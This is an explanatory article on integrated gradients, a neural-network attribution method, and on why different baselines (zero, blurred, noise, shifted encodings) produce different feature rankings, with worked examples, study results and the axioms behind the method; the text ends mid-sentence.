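# The choice of baseline in integrated gradients, and why different baselines rank features differently

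## What integrated gradients computes and what the baseline is for

Integrated gradients (IG) explains one output of a neural network by dividing it among the features of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Each feature's share is a number that is always relative to a second input, the baseline, which the user supplies. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as still the most widely used of its family. People often read the result as a ranking of which features mattered most. Changing the baseline can change this ranking even when the network and the input stay the same, and researchers have not settled on a rule for choosing a baseline.

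### Why the gradient is not enough

Integrated gradients treats a trained network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns a score. If the network has many outputs, as an image classifier does, the user picks one, usually the score of the winning class. An attribution is a number $a_i$ for each feature, its contribution to $F(x)$ relative to the baseline $x'$. Attributions are computed for one input at a time, so a pixel with a large attribution in one photograph may have an attribution of zero in another.

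In a linear model, each feature contributes its value times a fixed weight. A deep network has no such weights, and the nearest substitute is the gradient. Each of its components, the partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. One backward pass computes all of them, and multiplying each by the value of its feature gives a simple attribution method called gradient × input.

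Sundararajan and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a network of one feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can account for the rise. But the function is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0, and using the gradient as the attribution would assign no credit to $x$.

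This problem is called saturation, and it also occurs in functions without the ReLU's sharp corner. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose output rises by about 0.993 between 0 and 1 even though its gradient at 1 is only about 0.034. Large networks behave in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 at blends of a baseline image and a real photograph. The score of the correct class climbs while the photograph is still faint, then barely changes.

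### The formula

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a blend of the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the baseline, at $\alpha = 0.3$ every feature has covered 30% of the distance to its actual value, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the input itself. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line between them. The attribution is that average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the distance feature $i$ travels from the baseline to the input.

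For the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the line from baseline to input are $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the function's full rise from baseline to input. The gradient at the input is 0, so it doesn't reflect this rise.

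When a function has more than one feature, IG divides the change in output among them. Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. The blends are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the first value is always the smaller one. All along the line, the output has slope 1 with respect to $x_1$ and slope 0 with respect to $x_2$. IG therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ an attribution of 0, although $x_2$ changes three times as much.

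In both examples the attributions add up to the change in the output. This property, completeness, holds in general:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof adds up the formulas for all the features. By the chain rule, the quantity under the integral becomes the rate at which the output changes as $\alpha$ grows, so integrating it gives the total change in output from the baseline to the input. The proof works for any baseline, but it requires $F$ to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from the usual components.

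Because of completeness, each attribution can be read as an amount of the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore report that, when a network predicted whether one molecule was active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the whole score, but the baseline still affects how that score is divided among the features.

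### Computing it

No one can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 1$ and a baseline of zeros, this is gradient × input, which gives 0 for the ReLU function. With $m = 5$, the sum uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at only two of them, so the attribution is 0.8. With $m = 21$, it is about 0.95. Completeness makes this error easy to detect, because finding the correct total, 1, takes only two runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and using more steps if the sum is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to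 1,000. Recent work on language models uses step counts at the upper end of this range or beyond. For example, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

The number of steps needed depends partly on the baseline. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the line, the error in the total is at most $L \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2m$, a standard bound that *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) applies to sums of this kind. Doubling the steps halves the bound, and doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples it. The bound is only a rough guide for ReLU networks because their gradients jump.

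A small gap between the sum of the attributions and the true difference in output does not guarantee that the features are ranked correctly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the total, so an attribution that is too high can cancel one that is too low. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures the gap and the ranking separately, for a related method that credits paths through a network instead of input features. The gap was below 1% of the output difference even at the coarsest setting. On the vast majority of images, the list of top paths at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the list at 512 steps.

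*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted marker words in text datasets so that they determined the correct label, trained classifiers on the data, and counted how often the marker words ranked highest. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed IG's success rate by 3% or less in almost every configuration. With a reasonable number of steps, numerical error is probably not the reason features change rank in most cases.

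### Why there has to be a baseline

Saying that high blood pressure raised a patient's risk score means that the score would have been lower if the pressure had been different. How much lower depends on the pressure used for comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that people who assign blame to a cause compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. IG represents that case by a single input, the baseline. The plain gradient is also a comparison, but only between the input and its immediate neighbours. Under saturation, the model's output is nearly the same for all of these neighbours, so the gradient is close to zero. A more useful comparison needs a more distant input, which someone has to choose.

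But "absent" rarely has a meaning for a network. IG's formula comes from economics, where it is called the Aumann–Shapley value and divides a joint cost among participants. A joint project still has a cost if one participant stays out, but a network needs all $n$ numbers before it can return any score, so some value must stand in for the missing one. Zero is the common choice, but it usually has a meaning of its own. The Distill article gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features, where a value of zero describes a dying patient rather than a missing reading.

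A few models do have an input that represents missing information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that learned to read a mask as missing information because it was trained to fill in masked words. They point out that ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next word, have no equivalent.

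### From attributions to a ranking

IG gives each feature a signed number, which is positive if moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output on balance and negative if it lowered it. Suppose features A, B and C receive +0.5, −0.6 and +0.2. Ranking them by signed value gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by absolute value gives B, A, C. The signed ranking shows which features pushed the score up most, and the absolute ranking shows which moved it most in either direction.

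What a person would call one feature is often several inputs to the network. A colour pixel is three numbers, and the Distill article adds their attributions and then takes the absolute value. It also caps the values at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the picture, which leaves the very top of the ranking tied. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, takes absolute values first and then averages them over time to rank the recording channels. The order matters because +0.4 and −0.4 add up to 0, while their absolute values add up to 0.8.

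Words raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Madsen and colleagues add up the attributions over the vector, which preserves completeness. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) takes the L2 norm (the length) of the attribution vector, which loses both completeness and the sign. If token A has attributions of 0.5 and −0.5 and token B has 0.2 and 0.2, the sum ranks B higher and the norm ranks A higher. Bastings and colleagues compared several ways of reducing plain gradients to one score per token in BERT, a language model from 2018. On short film reviews, the norm ranked a single planted word first 99% of the time, while the mean of the same numbers did so in little more than 40% of cases.

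The choice of output also affects how IG ranks features. A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, and converts it into a probability. At any single point, the conversion multiplies every partial derivative by the same factor, so ranking features by gradient gives the same order for both outputs. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the factor varies, so using the probability gives some parts of the line more weight than others, which can change the order. In one configuration that Bastings and colleagues tested, IG found the planted word 71% of the time when explaining the logit and 48% when explaining the probability.

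None of these conventions is right for every purpose. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues compared attributions for heart recordings with the stretches that two experts had marked (*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, 2026). Absolute values agreed best with the experts on the standard recording, while a rescaled version that kept the signed order did best on a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same signal. They had only 20 cases and picked the best version on those same cases, so the result is weak evidence for preferring either convention. Sarpong and Commey ask that authors at least report how they grouped features and whether they used signed or absolute values.

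Researchers have applied IG to medical recordings, retinal photographs, machine translation and the screening of drug molecules. More recently, *GrAInS* (2025) used IG to find the most influential tokens in a prompt and steer a language model's output with them.

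## Why a different baseline gives a different ranking, and how far rankings move

Two people can explain the same output of the same network, group its inputs the same way, rank them by signed value, and still put different features first because they chose different baselines. For each feature, IG multiplies how far the feature is from its baseline value by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and both factors depend on the baseline.

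*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) calls these factors Delta and Cumulated Gradients. It recommends examining them separately because the sign of their product is hard to interpret on its own. The baseline affects both factors. It determines how much each feature changes and where the path runs, so a new baseline means averaging gradients taken at different inputs.

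### Distance alone can reverse the order

A linear model isolates the effect of distance from the baseline, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Suppose the model is $f = 3a + 2b$ and the input is $a = 1$, $b = 2$, so the output is 7. From the baseline (0, 0), $a$ changes by 1 at slope 3, for an attribution of 3, and $b$ changes by 2 at slope 2, for an attribution of 4, so $b$ ranks first. From the baseline (0, 1.5), the attribution of $a$ is still 3, but $b$ changes by only 0.5, for an attribution of 1, so $a$ ranks first. The attributions now add up to 4 instead of 7, because the output at the baseline has risen from 0 to 3.

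The two features tie when the baseline for $b$ is 0.5, and $a$ ranks first by signed value at any higher baseline for $b$. Ranking by absolute value can give a different order. If the baseline for $b$ is 4, $b$ falls to its actual value and gets an attribution of −4, which ranks last by signed value and first by absolute value.

In a linear model, a suitable baseline can produce any ranking of the features that have nonzero weights. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, a baseline value of $x_i - t_i / w_i$ gives it an attribution of $t_i$, and the values for all features can be chosen this way at once. For example, baseline values of 2/3 for $a$ and −3 for $b$ give them attributions of 1 and 10. Many such baselines contain values that real data could not, such as a negative age or a pixel brighter than white. The practical concern is how much rankings differ among baselines that a careful user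 might choose.

### Interactions spread the effect to other features

Changing the baseline value of $b$ in the linear model did not change the attribution of $a$. The same is true of any function that is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. When features interact, the baseline value of one feature also affects the slopes of the others.

The simplest case is the product $f = ab$. Its slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, and its slope with respect to $b$ is $a$. At the input (2, 3) the output is 6. The following three baselines all have an output of 0, so each leaves 6 to divide:

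| Baseline | Feature $a$: distance × average slope | Feature $b$: distance × average slope | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | $a$ |
| (0, 0) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | tie |
| (1, 0) | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | $b$ |

From (0, 1), the value of $b$ climbs from 1 to 3 along the line, so the average slope for $a$ is 2. From (0, 0), $b$ climbs from 0 to 3 and the average slope for $a$ is only 1.5. The distance that $a$ travels is 2 in both cases, so its attribution falls from 4 to 3 purely because $b$ starts somewhere else. For any baseline $(a', b')$ the difference between the two attributions is

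$$\mathrm{IG}_a - \mathrm{IG}_b = ab' - a'b$$

With positive inputs, this puts first the feature whose baseline value is the smaller fraction of its actual value.

Users often check a baseline by confirming that the model's score there is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. This check fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. An image classifier gives a near-zero score for a given class to many different images, so very different baselines can pass the check.

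Morasso and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They generated points with two features and two classes, and trained a small network that classified about 98% of them correctly. Then they explained one point from two baselines, both on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of one half. Both features had positive attributions when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, but one was negative when it was a distant boundary point. The line from the distant point crosses the boundary a second time on its way to the input, so the average includes steep slopes from two different places. The resulting attributions still satisfy completeness and correctly add up the slopes along their line, so Morasso and colleagues, who regard the mixed signs as a fault, can only be objecting to the choice of line.

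### A feature at its baseline value gets zero

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, however steep the slope, because its distance from the baseline is zero. For $f = ab$ with input (2, 3) and baseline (2, 0), IG attributes all 6 units of the output to $b$ and none to $a$, even though setting $a$ to 0 would also make the output 0.

The earlier example of a medical model that uses blood sugar has the same problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level, and a model that correctly predicts high risk. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero. The article shows the same effect in photographs. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale do not show up as important to the class "killer whale". Readers can choose another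 baseline colour in an interactive figure, and pixels of that colour then disappear from the attribution map instead.

This behaviour is intentional, because the baseline is supposed to represent missing features, and a missing feature should get no credit. It becomes a problem when the value that stands for "missing" also carries information. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with a network that distinguishes melanoma from harmless skin lesions. Melanomas are often dark, so a black baseline would give the lesion almost no attribution. The team used noise images as baselines instead.

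Features with values close to the baseline also need steeper slopes to get the same attribution as features further away. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with a black baseline, a pixel of 0.05 needs an average slope 18 times as steep as a pixel of 0.9. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, looked for this effect in ImageNet photographs with altered brightness or saturation. IG with a black baseline missed dark parts of the main object, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot.

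Other baselines favour other pixels:

- A blurred copy of the photograph differs most from the original at edges and fine texture. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so they tend to rank low. When Choi and colleagues used a blurred baseline on photographs that were already blurry, the maps showed little of use.
- A noise image gives each pixel a random distance. Choi and colleagues found that adjacent pixels of the same object could then get very different scores. A noise pixel that happens to match the input gets an attribution near zero, just as a black pixel does on a black baseline.
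- The image farthest from the input, which the Distill article also considers, sends every dark pixel to full brightness and every bright one to black. No pixel has a distance of zero, but a mid-grey pixel travels only half as far as a black or white one. The baseline also resembles a photographic negative, so it still contains much of the original picture.

Choi and colleagues stress that these preferences come from the baseline, not the network. They support this with maps for individual images, which clearly show the direction of each effect but not how often it changes which features rank highest.

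In tabular data, the baseline's effect depends on how the columns were prepared. Analysts often standardise a numerical column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A baseline of zeros then describes a person who is average in every respect, and the ranking tends to favour features on which the person being explained is unusual. A zero baseline is less suitable for categorical columns. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature with the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is one of the categories. With a zero baseline, that feature can get a nonzero attribution for anyone in categories 1 to 3 but never for anyone in category 0.

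A feature with zero attribution ranks at the bottom when features are sorted by absolute value, but above every feature with a negative attribution when they are sorted by signed value. In a signed ranking, it can therefore end up near the top if most features lowered the score.

### Lines through unfamiliar inputs

The average slope also has a weakness, because most of the inputs along the line are unlike anything in the training data. Blending a photograph with a black image gives a darkened photograph, which may still resemble the training data, but blending two photographs gives something like a double exposure. In a table, a column that only holds 0 or 1 takes every value in between.

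The baseline is also often unlike the data the model was trained on. For most pretrained image models, a black image is a statistical outlier, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, and so is uniform noise. In Sarpong and Commey's two-feature example, the line from a zero baseline starts outside the data, where the training data do not constrain the gradients. Even when both endpoints are realistic, the line between them may pass through states that make no physical sense, a concern that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises for models of the climate.

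Completeness does little to rule out this problem, just as it doesn't rule out numerical errors that cancel out. Suppose two features each change by 1 along the path, with average slopes of 2 and 1, so their attributions sum to 3. If the path went through different unfamiliar inputs and the average slopes became 0 and 3, the sum would still be 3, but the ranking would be reversed.

Such changes can arise even where the output is flat. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, followed a classifier's output from a black baseline to each of 100 ImageNet photographs. On average the output was flat at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. They describe the gradient spikes in the two flat stretches as noisier than those in between. Where the output is flat, the contributions of all pixels add up to about zero, but some pixels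 can still receive positive contributions that are cancelled by negative contributions from others. IG gives every part of the line equal weight, so these contributions count towards the final ranking.

Choi and colleagues measured how steadily the network's confidence in a class rises along the line from baseline to input. One would expect a steady rise if the baseline contains no evidence for the class and the input contains plenty. They computed the Spearman correlation between position on the line and confidence, which is 1 when confidence rises at every step. Across six image classifiers, the average for IG ranged from 0.28 for an EfficientNet to 0.88 for a Swin Transformer. The standard deviations were between 0.33 and 0.62, so confidence rose much less steadily for some images than for others. When confidence rises and then falls again, IG adds the positive contributions from the rise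 to the negative ones from the fall, and both may come from blends of baseline and input that the network would never receive in use.

A realistic baseline reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Training rewards a network for correct outputs on the training examples, and Myana and colleagues note that standard training does nothing to regularise the gradients with respect to the input. If two features $a$ and $b$ are always equal in a dataset, the functions $2a$, $2b$ and $a + b$ make identical predictions for every row. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), however, IG gives them attributions of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) respectively. Every point on the line from baseline to input satisfies $a = b$, as the data do, but the data do not determine which of these functions' gradients a trained network will have.

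### The same network with shifted inputs

What a zero baseline represents also depends on how the data is encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the network to match.

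The adjustment is simple. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its vector of weights and $b$ is its bias. If every input shifts by a constant vector $m$, changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the adjusted network gives each shifted digit the same scores that the original network gives the unshifted one. The two networks also have the same gradients and the same accuracy, 98.3%.

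IG with a baseline of zeros still produced different maps for the two networks. A neuron with one input shows why. With a weight of 3, a bias of 0.1 and an input of 0.8, its output is 2.5. If the input is shifted by −1 to −0.2 and the bias is raised to 3.1 to compensate, the output is still 2.5. But with a baseline of 0, IG attributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the input in the original neuron and 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 in the adjusted one.

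MNIST digits are white on a black background. The zero vector is a black image in the original encoding and a white image in the shifted one. When it is the baseline, pure black background pixels get zero attribution in the original encoding. In the shifted encoding, the pure white pixels in the digit's strokes get zero attribution instead, and the background pixels can rank at the top.

Kindermans and colleagues also tried a baseline image with every pixel set to the lowest value in the dataset. This value is 0 in the original encoding and −1 in the shifted one, so the baseline is black in both. Each pixel is therefore the same distance from the baseline in both encodings, and the two maps were identical.

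They could make this baseline fail too, with a shift that varied across the image. They added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and adjusted the biases as before. The uniform image no longer corresponded to the same picture for both networks, and the box appeared in the attributions. In a final test, they chose a drawing of a cat and calculated the shift that would make it appear in the attributions. Their formula divides the desired attribution by the gradient, much like the recipe for linear models above. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the IG attributions for a digit with both the zero baseline and the minimum-value baseline.

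Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that a transformation with no effect on the model's predictions should have no effect on the attributions. IG satisfies this for constant shifts if the user shifts the baseline along with the data. The distance is then $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, the slopes along the line are the same, and neither the box nor the cat appears. The failures in these tests come from specifying a baseline as a number, such as zero or the minimum, without checking what that number represents.

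Image models scale pixels differently, so a vector of zeros can represent different images. It is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. After standardisation, it is the average colour of the dataset. Two papers that both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different images, and readers can only tell if the papers also describe how the inputs were prepared.

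### Measured differences between rankings

Few studies directly measure how far rankings move when only the baseline changes, and many compare attribution maps by eye. Kindermans and colleagues, for instance, show photographs for which two baselines give visibly different maps for the image classifier VGG16. Morasso and colleagues describe a neuroimaging study in which Dolci and colleagues compared black images, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and mixed noise as baselines for a classification task. The attributions depended on the baseline, but Morasso and colleagues do not report by how much.

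Morasso and colleagues generated 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, of which 53 carried information about the class, and trained a convolutional network on them. For one image, they compared a baseline on the decision boundary, selected by their method, with a random one. The boundary baseline gave only positive attributions, while the random one gave both positive and negative ones. A change of sign can move a feature from the top of a signed ranking to the bottom. Ranking by absolute value hides such changes, which may be one reason studies differ on how sensitive IG is to the baseline.

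Indirect evidence comes from removal tests, which replace highly ranked features and measure how the output changes. Many of these tests use only the order of the features, so if two baselines give different scores on the same images and network, their rankings must differ. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG's score on 500 ImageNet photographs was 0.156 with a zero baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one. Similar scores are harder to interpret, because two different orders can do equally well. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found little difference in such scores between four baselines for text, but this doesn't show whether the same words ranked highest. Results can also vary with the dataset. Haug and colleagues found large differences between baselines on most of their five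 tabular datasets but none on a set of credit card transactions.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, the study of depression and brain recordings, comes closest to a direct measurement. It used an existing dataset of recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, with one channel for each of 19 electrodes. The study split the participants into five groups and trained five networks, testing each on the group left out of its training. It then ran IG with 100 steps on 4,000 two-second segments that the networks had classified correctly, once with a baseline of zeros and once with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. To rank the channels, it averaged the absolute attributions over time, participants and networks.

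The study compares two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of channel pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the highest-ranked channels, the study uses the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both lists divided by the number in either. If two top-three lists share two channels, their index is 2/4, or 0.5.

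The authors describe tau as "consistently high" across the five networks and the overlap of the top one, three and five channels as fairly steady. They plot the values but do not state them in the text. They conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable under the baselines they tried.

There is reason to expect stable rankings in this design. Every channel is standardised, so zero is the channel's average, and the noise baseline varies around that average. If the signal and the noise are both roughly normally distributed, switching from zeros to noise makes the typical distance between input and baseline about 1.4 times as large in every channel. Because this factor is nearly the same for all channels, it changes their order little. Replacing a black baseline image with a white one is a much more drastic change, because it reduces some distances to zero and raises others to their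 maximum.

Averaging over thousands of segments also removes much of the variation that a single explanation would show. Attributions for particular moments within the recordings were too unstable across participants and networks to interpret. The methods section describes the alternative to the zero baseline as Gaussian noise, but the results section describes it as specific to each participant. The study supports only the claim that a ranking of 19 standardised and heavily averaged channels can survive a mild change of baseline.

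The same study found much larger differences between some attribution methods. IG agreed closely with Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer, with a tau of 0.93. With 19 channels there are 171 pairs, so about 6 pairs were in opposite orders. DeepSHAP, another method that measures attributions relative to reference inputs, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, or roughly 50 pairs in opposite orders. But DeepSHAP used 40 randomly selected training segments as its reference, so it differed from IG in both procedure and baseline, and the study does not separate their effects.

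Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Baselines may account for part of this. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) examined several methods on simulated tabular data and concluded that differences between baselines were the main cause of disagreement. It also showed that a baseline can be chosen to favour particular features, which distorts rankings. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so a feature's distance from its baseline still affected its attribution, but its baseline value could do little to change another feature's slope. With real data, where features do interact, both effects would occur.

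## What the axioms settle and what they leave open

When two baselines rank features differently, that alone does not show which ranking is better. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could decide such questions, because in every test they considered, a bad result could come from the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method, and they saw no way to tell which. They relied instead on axioms, properties that any sensible attribution method should have, and argued that these single out IG. Part of their argument was wrong, but later authors repaired it. The repaired argument supports IG as a method, but it applies equally to every baseline and so gives no reason to choose one over another.

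### The axioms and the methods that break them

One of the axioms is completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the change in output. The others that matter here are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. If a patient differs from the baseline only in age and has a higher risk score, age must get some credit.
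- Dummy: a feature that the function does not use gets zero. In $f(a, b) = 3a$, the attribution of $b$ is always 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. It makes no difference whether a network computes $2(a + b)$ or $2a + 2b$.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. If a pixel gets 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it gets 0.3 in their average.
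- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. For $f = a + b$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each gets 1.
- Affine scale invariance: a feature's units and zero point do not affect the attributions, provided the model, the input and the baseline all change together. A temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

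Several older methods fail one of these. The plain gradient breaks sensitivity because of saturation. So do deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, which pass a signal from the output back to the input and discard it at some ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a small network:

$$f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big)$$

With $a$ fixed at 3, the output falls steadily from 2 to 0 as $b$ rises from 0 to 2. Both methods still give $b$ an attribution of zero, because the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is negative and their rules block negative signals.

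DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) get around saturation by using larger steps in place of gradients, but they break implementation invariance. The network above always has the same output as this one:

$$g(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $a$ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, it goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The difference in DeepLIFT's attributions could matter in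 practice, because two training runs can reach different weights that compute the same function.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that one form of the popular method SHAP violates the dummy axiom. This form averages the model's output over training examples that share some of the input's values, so an unused feature can get credit through its correlation with a used one. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features, but this form of SHAP still gave the other seven nonzero attributions. Someone checking whether a model uses a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that it does.

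IG satisfies all seven axioms wherever its integral is well behaved. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that completeness requires more than a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere, which Sundararajan and colleagues thought was enough. Cantor's staircase meets this condition, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with a bounded rate of change, which include common networks, as long as the gradient exists at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. For $\max(a, b)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradient exists nowhere on the line, because the line runs along the crease where $a = b$. IG is then undefined, and the user has to move the baseline or the input off the crease.

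### The 2017 argument for the straight line

IG belongs to a larger family, the path methods. A path method follows some path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the changes in output that its own movement produces:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\, dt$$

With the straight line as the path, this is the formula for IG.

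From a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about dividing the cost of a joint project, Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate the role of symmetry with $f = ab$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). In a unit square with $a$ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of $a$ is the area under the path and the attribution of $b$ is the area above it. The areas add up to 1, as completeness requires. They are equal for the straight line but not for a path that bows to one side. Two interchangeable features get equal attributions in every function only if they have equal values at every point of the path.

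But the symmetry axiom applies only to features that have the same starting value and the same ending value. Lerma and Lucas show that a method can use the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. For example, it could move $a$ all the way first and then move $b$. For $f = ab$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), that path attributes 0 to $a$ and 3 to $b$, whereas IG attributes 1.5 to each. Lerma and Lucas describe their construction as artificial and see no reason to use it in place of IG, but it proves that symmetry alone does not single out the straight line.

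### How the theorem failed and how to repair it

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identified a deeper problem in the use of Friedman's theorem. Friedman's proof assumes a cost-sharing problem in which more demand never lowers the total cost and no participant pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, and its attributions can be negative, so the theorem does not apply. The claim that only path methods satisfy the four axioms was false as stated, at least for the kind of path Friedman considered.

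Those paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever reverses direction, and Friedman's theorem also allows weighted averages over many of them. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with $f = ab$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path takes a detour:

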